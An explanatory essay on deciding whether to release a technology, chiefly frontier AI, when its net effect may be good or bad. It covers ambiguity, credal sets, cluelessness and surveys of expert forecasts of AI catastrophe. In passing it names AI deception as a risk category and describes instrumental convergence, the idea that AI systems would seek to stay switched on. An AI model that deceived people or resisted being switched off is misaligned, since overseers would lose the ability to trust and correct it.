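# Justifying the development of a technology when its net effect may be good or bad

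## The decision and the ideas needed to state it

Developers of new technologies often have to decide whether to build or release something before anyone knows what effects it will have. The *net effect* of a release is all the good it does minus all the harm, compared with the *baseline*, which is what would happen if the developer held back. The *sign* of the net effect is positive when the good outweighs the harm and negative when the harm outweighs the good. For most products, there is little doubt about the sign. But for some technologies, including the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI), informed people disagree about the sign even when they look at the same evidence, and that evidence may be too weak to support even an estimate of how likely the harm is.

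The question is whether a developer who cared about everyone affected, and who read the evidence honestly, could reasonably choose to release a technology whose net effect may be good or bad. This is a question about rational choice, not law. A "yes" could mean that release is required or only that it is permitted, since some rules of choice require a single option while others permit several. A developer who shows only that release is permitted has not shown that holding back would be a mistake.

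### Known odds, best guesses and ambiguity

A developer who cannot foresee the outcome may still know the odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where calculation or past statistics give the spread of outcomes over a group of similar instances. A champagne maker, for example, cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes a production cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where too few similar instances exist for past results to yield a probability, such as a manufacturer's decision whether to enlarge a factory.

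Most new technologies are like the factory, in that there is no sound basis for calculating the probabilities of their outcomes. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) contrasted roulette with matters for which no scientific basis exists for a calculable probability, including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and "the obsolescence of a new invention". "We simply do not know," he wrote of these matters, adding that people still have to act, and do so as if they had a proper calculation behind them.

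A developer with no record of similar releases might still weigh the arguments, arrive at a 5% chance of serious harm, and be willing to act on that number. This is the second condition, uncertain odds with a firm best guess, where the guess is a single probability that the person is prepared to use as if it were known. Knight thought that practical people always end up in this condition. Suppose one person knows that an urn holds three red balls to every black one, and another knows only that it holds both colours. Knight held that the second person would have to bet as though the chances were equal. If Knight was right, his distinction would make no difference to what anyone does in a single decision taken on its own.

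Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) gives a reason to doubt that. It describes a similar pair of urns, one holding black and white balls in equal numbers and the other holding them in an unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but more evidence supports that figure for the first urn than for the second. Keynes called the amount of evidence its "weight", and was unsure whether weight ought to affect action. The *Treatise* also describes a case in which even a rough ranking of probabilities fails. Someone setting out on a walk wonders whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes was prepared to argue that rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not.

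The third condition is *ambiguity*, uncertainty in which the evidence does not support any single probability. The term comes from Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he tied ambiguity to the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information. Unanimity matters a good deal for technology. Ambiguity can be high even where information is plentiful, if the studies conflict or if nobody can tell how far they apply to the case. Ellsberg's examples included the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

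Ambiguity also comes in degrees. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) calls uncertainty "bounded" when a probability is known only to lie within certain limits, say between 10% and 20%. Limits of 1.99% and 2% come close to known odds, while limits of 1% and 99% come close to knowing nothing about the probability. Sunstein uses "ignorance" for the more extreme case in which people cannot even name the kinds of harm they face.

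### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's best-known thought experiment combines known odds and ambiguity in one urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A person chooses between bets I and II on a random draw of one ball, and then, with the urn unchanged, between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
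| II: on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Each preference looks sensible on its own. Bet I wins on exactly 30 balls, while bet II wins on anywhere from 0 to 60. Bet IV wins on exactly 60 balls, while bet III wins on anywhere from 30 to 90.

However, no probabilities are consistent with both preferences. The chances of drawing red, black and yellow are r, b and y. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so anyone who goes by probabilities will take the bet with the better chance of winning. Preferring I to II then requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r and contradicts the first requirement. In terms of balls, the first preference makes sense only if the person expects fewer than 30 black balls, and the second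 only if they expect fewer than 30 yellow ones, but there are 60 black and yellow balls in total. A dislike of gambling cannot explain the pattern, because all four bets have the same two prizes and the algebra holds for any value a person puts on them.

These choices violate the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage had made central to the theory of rational choice. It holds that a choice between two options should not depend on circumstances in which both give the same result. If the ball is yellow, bets I and II both pay nothing and bets III and IV both pay $100, so yellow should not affect either comparison, and a person who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. Ellsberg put such questions to economists and statisticians who knew the principle well. Some, including Paul Samuelson, followed it. Others reconsidered and stood by choices that violated it, including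 Savage when Ellsberg last asked him.

Ellsberg reports that many people would still rather bet on red than on yellow after someone removes one red ball from the urn, so they accept slightly worse odds in order to know what the odds are. People also remain reluctant to bet on unknown odds after seeing a little evidence. In a related version with two urns, one with an unknown mix of red and black balls, people who had seen one red and one black ball drawn from the unknown urn still paid much less to draw from it than they would pay to draw from the urn with known contents.

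Ellsberg gathered these answers informally. Later experiments have often found the same pattern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), but some suggest that it is rarer than people usually suppose, and one rival explanation is that bettors suspect the game is rigged. People also dispute whether the choices are wise. Either way, the choices show that ambiguity is different from having a definite probability for black but struggling to put a figure on it. Someone in that position would still choose in line with some value of b, and no value of b yields these choices.

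### Expected value when the probability is a range

The standard way of scoring an uncertain option is its *expected value*, the average of its possible results with each result weighted by its probability. For an option a, with value a(s) in each possible state of the world s, and a probability p(s) for each state:

Eₚ(a) = sum over all states s of p(s) × a(s)

The formula requires a single probability assignment p, but under ambiguity a person's evidence leaves many assignments reasonable. The usual remedy is to keep them all in a set called a *credal set*, written P, which some philosophers call a representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which every member holds a precise opinion and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs. In the urn example, every member assigns red a probability of 1/3, while their probabilities for black cover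 every value from 0 to 2/3.

Each member can work out an expected value for an option, so the option now has a range of expected values where it used to have one. The ends of the range have names:

- Lower expected value of a = the smallest Eₚ(a) for any p in P
- Upper expected value of a = the largest Eₚ(a) for any p in P

Ellsberg gave the $100 prize a value of 6 and the $0 prize a value of 0. Bet I then has an expected value of 2 and bet IV has an expected value of 4, whichever probability in the set is used. The expected value of bet II ranges from 0 to 4, and that of bet III from 2 to 6. The popular choices are bets I and IV, whose expected values do not depend on the probability used.

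Picking one probability from the set and ignoring the rest can make the answer depend on an arbitrary choice. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of several bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. A bet paying 4 on tails and nothing on heads has the highest expected value if the chance of heads is below 2/5. A bet paying 3 on heads and 2 on tails is best between 2/5 and 2/3, and a bet paying 4 on heads and nothing on tails is best above 2/3. All three ranges overlap the permitted one, so the choice of a single probability in effect determines which bet is chosen.

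### A release with an ambiguous sign

Suppose a developer has a finished system and can release it fully, hold it back, or make a limited release with fewer users and tighter safeguards. For simplicity, assume the system turns out either harmless or harmful, and let p be the chance that it is harmful. The figures below are invented and measure good and harm to everyone the decision affects, not the developer's profit, on a scale where holding back counts as zero.

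| Option | If harmless | If harmful | Expected value | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +10 | −90 | 10 − 100p | +8 | −10 |
| Limited release | +4 | −11 | 4 − 15p | +3.7 | +1.0 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting each result by its chance gives full release an expected value of 10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p, or 10 − 100p. For limited release, the expected value is 4 × (1 − p) − 11 × p, or 4 − 15p.

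The *break-even probability* is the value of p at which the expected net effect is zero. If an option gains G when the system is harmless and loses L when it is harmful, the break-even probability is G ÷ (G + L). For full release, this is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.10. The expected net effect of full release is positive when the chance of harm is below 0.10 and negative when it is above. The limited release breaks even at 4 ÷ 15, or about 0.27.

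If the developer knew that p was 0.05, full release would have an expected value of +5. Its expected net effect would be positive, even though it could still end in disaster, with a loss of 90. The sign is ambiguous only when p is uncertain and its plausible values fall on both sides of the break-even point, so a chance of disaster is not enough by itself. Suppose one competent team of assessors estimates p at 2%, another estimates it at 20%, and nobody can give a good reason for dismissing either figure or anything in between. The credal set then contains every p from 0.02 to 0.20. Both formulas are linear in p, so the lowest and highest expected values occur at the ends of that range. The expected value of full release ranges from −10 to +8, so its sign is ambiguous. The expected value of the limited release ranges from +1.0 to +3.7, so it is positive for every p in the set.

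A comparison of two options has to use the same probability for both, because their ranges alone don't show which is better at a given p. The range for limited release lies wholly inside the range for full release, but full release is better when p is below about 0.07 (the point at which 10 − 100p equals 4 − 15p), and limited release is better when p is above it.

Break-even reasoning sometimes settles a decision without precise probabilities. Sunstein imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Analysts can recommend it without knowing which figure is likelier, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The method fails when costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion and nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. It also can't settle whether to choose full release, because the break-even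 probability of 0.10 falls inside the range of reasonable probabilities.

The example is much simpler than any real release. It gives "hold back" a value of zero at every p, as if the baseline were known, but rivals might release something similar anyway, with better or worse safeguards. Ellsberg warned that confidence about a familiar course of action can rest on overlooking "some treacherous possibilities". The example also assumes the evidence is fixed, although a developer can often narrow the range of p before committing, by testing a system or releasing it in stages. It uses the same p for both kinds of release, following Troffaes's simplifying assumption that the state of the world does not depend on the decision, but a developer's safeguards may change the chance of harm as well as its size. Adding everyone's gains and losses into one total ignores who bears the harm and whether they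 agreed to the danger. With only two outcomes, the table also leaves out possibilities nobody has thought of, including what Knight described as events so unexpected by anyone that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

Even in this simplified form, the choice depends on what a developer should do with a range of probabilities, and three rules give different instructions:

- *Expected value with a single best guess*: settle on one probability and choose the option with the highest expected value on it.
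- *Maximality*: rule out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the credal set.
- *Gamma-maximin*: choose the option whose lower expected value is highest.

When the credal set contains a single probability, all three give the same answer, so a developer who knows the odds doesn't need to choose among them.

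## Ambiguity or ordinary uncertainty: should beliefs be sets of probabilities?

Many people would tell the developer in the release example to think harder and settle on a single probability between the two teams' 2% and 20%. If that is good advice, the example involves only ordinary uncertainty, and the developer can decide by expected value.

### The argument from arbitrariness

The usual argument for keeping a set of probabilities runs as follows:

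1. Some evidence is so thin, or so conflicting, that it does not single out one probability.
2. Whatever number a person picks in such a case, the evidence supports nearby numbers just as well.
3. Picking one and discarding the others is therefore arbitrary.
4. Beliefs should not be more definite than the evidence warrants.
5. So the person should keep all the probabilities that the evidence leaves standing.

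In a much-used example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Carr (2019) remarks in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that nothing here obviously favours a probability of 0.44 over 0.78 or 0.21. The evidence about the bag is incomplete. In other situations there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts, as in a trial where the prosecution and the defence have both made strong, detailed cases. The developer's situation, with its two teams, is more like the trial.

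The argument is about what the evidence warrants, not how finely people can introspect. Nobody can tell a confidence of 0.8 from one of 0.8000000000000001, but defenders of sets think that even a reasoner who could should decline to put an exact number on the toothpaste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one defender, Mark Kaplan, complaining that people with exact probabilities for everything are "not giving evidence its due". Critics mostly accept that evidence can be this poor, but they deny that it leaves all the candidate numbers equally good, or that a belief has to be as indefinite as the evidence behind it.

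### Simple and complex cluelessness

Some kinds of ignorance do not require a set of probabilities. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks when people are clueless about an action, meaning that they have no justified view on whether it or the alternative has the better total consequences.

Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. Both get home slightly earlier or later, they delay or hurry other people, and before long some couple conceives a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do is a consequence of stopping. These effects will almost certainly matter more than one safe crossing. They will not actually cancel out, because the sum of many random gains and losses tends to drift away from zero, but the expected difference they make between helping and walking on is zero. For every way helping could lead to a murderous dictator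 in the next century, there is an equally plausible way walking on could lead to the same dictator. If each has probability q and the dictator does harm H, the two contribute −qH + qH = 0 to the comparison, however large H is. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks that people who go by expected value can ignore it.

*Complex cluelessness* is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are specific reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one option to be systematically better, other specific reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. The standard calculation counts the deaths it prevents among children under five. It leaves out the effect on population size, which is hard to estimate because child mortality also affects birth rates, and people disagree about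 whether a larger population would be good. The omitted effects could be larger than the counted ones. The arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation are also of different kinds, so they can't be matched against each other like the two stories about the dictator, and the odds aren't fifty-fifty just because the arguments are inconclusive.

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni uses the example of a pause in AI development, which might give safety researchers and political institutions time to catch up. It might also come too early to help with the systems that matter, let unused computing power accumulate, or bind only the careful developers. After a lot of thought, a person may be unable to say whether a pause makes catastrophe more or less likely, yet not think the two possibilities equally likely. This attitude is recognisable, though DiGiovanni is not sure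 it is the right one to take to a pause.

Greaves is tentative too, and allows that the orthodox answer, which is to settle on a probability somehow and maximise expected value, may be correct. One reason to think so is that complex cluelessness is common in everyday life. People choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children have good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and most of them cope. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, is less hesitant, and calls the orthodox answer the "Naïve Response" because it makes the uncertainty look much shallower than it is. The comparison with everyday life may also prove less than it seems to, because someone who calmly picks a degree course may never have had a probability that it would turn out better.

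### The small-improvement test

It can be hard to tell whether two options are equally good or whether nothing settles how they compare. One test is to improve either option slightly. If the two were equal, the improved option should now be better.

Suppose first that the developer knows p is exactly 0.10. Full release then has an expected value of 0, the same as holding back. If full release also brings a benefit of 0.5 whether or not the system turns out to be harmful, its expected value rises to +0.5, and it is better than holding back.

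With the set from 0.02 to 0.20, the same bonus doesn't settle which option is better. Full release is now worth 10.5 − 100p, which ranges from −9.5 to +8.5, so it is still much better than holding back at 0.02 and much worse at 0.20. The two options therefore cannot have been equal before the bonus was added. They were *incomparable*, meaning that neither was better on every probability in the set and they were not equal on all of them. Full release would need a bonus of more than 10 to be better on every probability, and holding back would need one of more than 8.

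Small additions to the evidence work in the same way. DiGiovanni imagines someone who gives some weight to an open letter in favour of a pause, which has nearly 34,000 signatures, but who still can't say whether a pause would do more good than harm. If the count rises to 40,000, the case for a pause is a little stronger. That would be enough to persuade someone who had thought the two sides exactly balanced, but the person in the example still couldn't say whether a pause would do more good than harm.

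The test shows whether a person regards two options as equal, but it can't establish that they ought to find them incomparable. Someone who has a definite best guess but struggles to work out what it is might hesitate in the same way, with or without the bonus.

### Averaging over the set

The most direct way to replace a set of probabilities with a single one is to average them. The developer weights each probability by how plausible it seems and acts on the weighted average. If the developer gives the two teams' probabilities equal weight, the average is 0.11 and the expected value of full release is −1.

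The result of using equal weights depends on the scale, so equal weights are not neutral. Spreading the weight evenly over all values from 0.02 to 0.20 also gives 0.11. Spreading it evenly over doublings, so that the range from 2% to 4% gets as much weight as the range from 10% to 20%, gives about 0.078, and the expected value of full release becomes about +2.2. The second scale is no less natural than the first, since people often think about small risks in terms of "twice as likely" or "ten times as likely". DiGiovanni illustrates the general point with Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1. The chance that a side is shorter than one half is 1/2 if the probability is spread evenly over lengths, but 1/4 if it is spread evenly over the areas of the faces.

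Gregory Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends weighting candidate probabilities unequally. Lewis might entertain both 5% and 70% as the chance of rain tomorrow, but one will seem more reasonable than the other, and a set without weights leaves out that difference. Such a set also lets a single probability function block a comparison on which all the others agree.

DiGiovanni replies that impressions about the weights often conflict just as the original evidence did, and that a person can take them into account without arriving at an exact number. In the release example, if w is the weight on the pessimistic team, the average is 0.02 + 0.18w, which stays below 0.10 as long as w is less than about 44%. A developer who can say only that w should be between 30% and 60% gets averages from 0.074 to 0.128, so the sign is as ambiguous as before. If the developer has good reason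 to give the pessimists no more than a third of the weight, the average stays below 0.10 and the sign is settled. Lewis is therefore right about cases where people know something about which assessors to trust, but that knowledge has to be fairly definite to help.

Defenders of averaging must also accept that the popular pattern of choices in Ellsberg's urn problem is a mistake, because anyone who acts on a single average has a single value for the chance of drawing black.

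### Best guesses that would change easily

Lewis thinks that a person can always come up with a best guess, and that what feels like a deeper uncertainty is the guess being *fragile*, or likely to change a lot with more evidence or thought. For both of Keynes's urns, the best guess at the chance of drawing white is one half. Seeing a few balls drawn and put back could change that guess a lot for the urn with the unknown mix, but would not change it at all for the urn with the known mix.

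Lewis redraws Greaves's distinction on this basis. In simple cluelessness there is no hope of improving the guess, so more thought is pointless. In complex cluelessness an hour or a decade of thought would change the guess, and is worth doing when the stakes are high. But someone who has to choose right now should go with the guess they have.

Sets of probabilities can explain why someone would rather bet on an urn with known contents, but fragility cannot, because a firm 8% and a fragile 8% both give full release an expected value of +2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that adjusted expected values for fragility would depart from orthodoxy as much as sets do. Lewis would not want that adjustment. On this view, a fragile guess is a reason to investigate further, but it gets full weight once the investigation is over.

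Forecasting provides the evidence that such guesses are worth acting on. In December 2017 the website Good Judgment Open asked whether any EU country besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries and entered 10%. No country scheduled one. Lewis reports Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between forecast and outcome. In the version used here, zero is perfect and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Lewis scored 0.02 on the referendum question and about 0.23 across all questions, while the median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32. Someone whose set of probabilities for a referendum included values above 50% could not have said that an even-odds bet against one was better than no bet.

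DiGiovanni doubts that this record carries over to unfamiliar subjects. Nobody has scored forecasts of how an action changes the distant future, and the value of an action depends on many such estimates at once, so a moderate spread in each can add up to a very wide spread overall. Lewis answers that geopolitical forecasters often have to extrapolate as well. For example, a forecaster estimating in early 2019 whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff could look up staff turnover, but had no formula for how much to adjust for a rumour that his job was at risk.

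Both have a point, but a developer needs more than a guess that beats chance, because the choice between full release and holding back depends on whether the probability of harm is above or below 10%. Lewis notes that rounding forecasts into broad bands makes them less accurate, especially for the best forecasters. Skilled people can evidently make fine distinctions about elections and resignations, but it doesn't follow that they can tell 8% from 12% for a system unlike any before it.

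Even if the evidence does not require a single number, adopting one may be harmless. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that a person who cares only about accuracy may move from a set of probabilities to one of its members without new evidence, but may not widen a single probability into a set. If both moves were allowed, someone whose evidence supported a 10% chance of intelligent life on other planets could widen that to anything from 0 to 100%, then narrow it to 90% because that was more fun to believe. Similarly, a developer who faces real ambiguity about a release may adopt 5% as a working figure, but one whose evidence supports 15% may not declare the matter ambiguous and then settle on 5%. Accuracy isn't the only concern when other people bear the harm, and they could still object to a working figure the developer chose for convenience.

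### What bets reveal

On an older view, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Proponents argue that everyone who has to choose has such a price, and therefore a single probability, whether they admit it or not.

A developer whose probabilities of harm range from 0.02 to 0.20 could sensibly buy a ticket that pays $1 if the technology does harm for less than 2 cents, sell one for more than 20 cents, and decline to trade in between. A person who goes by a single probability has no such gap, because at any price at least one side of the trade has an expected value of zero or more. The developer can name a single price if pressed, but Kaplan replied that a number given under compulsion need not have any reason behind it.

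Developers can't always decline to trade, since holding back is also a choice. But choosing full release over holding back would show at most that a developer's probability is below 0.10, and may not show even that. DiGiovanni points out that a person can suspend judgment about the total consequences and decide on other grounds, such as a duty not to harm. Elga separately objects that people whose beliefs are sets of probabilities may turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit, but this objection concerns how to act on a set over a series of choices.

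### Where the set should end

Carr argues that the arbitrariness objection to single probabilities also applies to ranges. If the evidence about the toothpaste is too poor to favour 0.5 over 0.51, it is surely too poor to favour the range from 0.2 to 0.8 over the range from 0.2 to 0.80001. Defenders of ranges could reply that both ranges are reasonable, but then their opponents can say that several single numbers are reasonable too. Carr concludes that poor evidence calls at most for uncertainty about what one ought to believe, and that the beliefs themselves can stay precise.

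DiGiovanni concedes that the set's boundaries are arbitrary and attributes this to beliefs being vague, but holds that such a set is still less arbitrary than a single probability. Mogensen mentions letting probabilities belong to the set to a greater or lesser degree, though Lewis suspects that people would then use the degrees as weights and go back to averaging the probabilities.

Carr's objection is strongest when an edge lies close to a break-even probability. In the release example, the upper edge could lie anywhere from 0.11 to 0.26, and full release would still have an ambiguous sign and limited release would still be positive throughout. Moving a single best guess from 0.09 to 0.11, however, would reverse the sign of full release.

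The harder problem is that nobody has a rule for how wide the set should be. The clearest candidate is the *chance grounding thesis*, which Roger White, a philosopher who is critical of sets, formulated as the idea behind them. Under this thesis, people may have an exact probability only when they know the objective chance. Otherwise, their set must include every value the chance could have, given their evidence. If a coin came from a factory that makes coins of any bias, the set for heads would run from 0 to 1.

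James Joyce, one of the main defenders of sets, does not accept the thesis, and a case that Carr describes shows the problem with it. An urn contains 50 coins that land heads three times in four and 50 that land tails three times in four, and someone draws one at random. The coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.75 or 0.25, and nobody knows which, so the thesis requires people to keep both figures. But both kinds of coin were equally likely to be drawn, so the sensible probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. People can therefore be entitled to an exact probability without knowing the chance.

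The thesis would also make most sets useless. People almost never know objective chances outside games of chance, so most sets would run from 0 to 1, and such a set never narrows. However strong the evidence that a system is harmless, some probability of harm in the set started close enough to 1 to remain high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *belief inertia*. The statistician Peter Walley's answer was to start from a slightly narrower set, which can yield reasonable conclusions, but someone has to decide how much narrower.

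The developer must still judge which probabilities the evidence gives good reason to exclude. Lewis objects that equally sensible people can arrive at different sets from the same evidence, and that the verdict often depends heavily on which set they use. If the developer finds a reason to cut the pessimistic team's figure to 9%, full release has a positive expected net effect on every probability in the set. If the developer admits a third team whose figure is 30%, even the limited release becomes ambiguous, because its lowest expected value across the set is −0.5. A developer who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by choosing whose estimates to take seriously.

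## How ambiguous is the net effect of frontier AI?

Estimates of the risk from frontier AI vary widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

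### What forecasters expect

Newer studies cover nearer dates and smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of risk over several rounds and could revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design. Assuming practical safeguards, the average was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. "Catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, so these figures can't be compared with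 estimates of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts by a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, alongside "superforecasters" with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. A few weeks later they forecast some of the benefits in the same way, which the institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

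| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and US life expectancy is now 79. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert also expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Most median forecasts of average life satisfaction worldwide, on a scale from 0 to 10, rise only from 5.44 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040.

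The balance can be estimated very roughly. Rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the chance of catastrophe this century. If a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of today's population, or about 820 million people, the extra risk amounts to at least 66 million expected deaths. Saving 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases would take nearly 60 years to offset them. Ten extra years of life for everyone, not only Americans, would outweigh both the expected deaths and the lives saved. But if a catastrophe killed everyone, the loss of all future generations might outweigh those extra years. People could therefore accept every median in the table and still disagree about whether the net effect is good or bad.

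Forecasters asked directly about AI's net effect more often expect it to be good than bad. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. People can expect a good outcome and still want slower development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

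The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, came closest to asking about a break-even probability. It asked national security professionals how much risk of an AI-induced catastrophe would change their minds about pushing to maintain US leadership in AI. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the risk was already at or above their threshold.

None of these studies estimates how much difference a single release makes, which is what a developer needs to know. The whole industry produces the gap between slow and rapid progress, and one company's share of it could be large or close to zero.

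### Disagreement, error and ambiguity

Ellsberg counted disagreement as one source of ambiguity. But experts can also disagree because some of them have made mistakes, and such mistakes explain part of the spread in these estimates.

Estimates of AI risk depend partly on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment fell in the 40–60% band at an event on AI risk at Harvard. These people had chosen to attend. Individual researchers who give their numbers to journalists are an even more selective group. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% for extinction with no timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI development.

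Some low estimates are suspect too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may still be right, but a low estimate from someone who has never heard the main argument for a risk is weak evidence that the risk is low.

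Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the 2023 survey, the median dates for full automation of labour and for machines that could do most jobs about as well as a typical person were more than 69 years apart. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The answers were mostly about things other than extinction, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily name misinformation as their biggest worry.

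Other disagreement persists after much more careful discussion. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to spend eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

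Agreement can also be misleading. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, including published surveys of experts, in which case their agreement adds almost no evidence.

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. A single probability distribution can represent one expert's uncertainty, but combining experts who disagree requires deciding how much weight to give each one, usually based on past results. This is becoming possible for forecasts of what AI can do. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the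 Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them in September 2026, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction in time to use the scores.

At least one side in the eight-week exercise was probably badly wrong, but a developer who can't tell which side it was can't narrow the range of reasonable probabilities. A developer may drop an estimate after finding something wrong with it, provided the same test applies to high and low estimates. It would be fair to set aside the estimates from both the Harvard audience and the researchers who didn't know the arguments, but that would still leave estimates of 0.12% and 20%, more than 150 times apart, from people who had heard each other out.

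### Why the record does not narrow the range

Insurers would normally use past cases to narrow such a range, but there has been no AI catastrophe on this scale. ChatGPT was released about four years ago. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year, the probability of four years without one would be 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If it were 0.01% a year, the probability would be almost 100%. Four safe years are therefore barely evidence for the lower figure. Even if the chance were 50% a year, the probability of four safe years would be one in sixteen. The systems also change from year to year, so safe years with older models provide only limited evidence about the next one.

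Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI, which is a more basic problem than not knowing how often each harm occurs. When a company tests a new drug, by contrast, regulators know what liver damage looks like and how to measure it, but not how often the drug causes it. *Dark Speculation*, their paper, divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined and those known only to God. People tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

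They propose moving catastrophes from the third group into the second by inventing them in detail. This is modelled on a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb in Atlanta, given the street corner, the wind direction and the amount of radioactive caesium. For AI, one team would write a scenario, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreading it through the New York subway. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely the scenario is over a given period and how much it would cost. An agency would use their estimates and any real events to revise the risk estimate, publish it with the scenario, and commission the next scenario.

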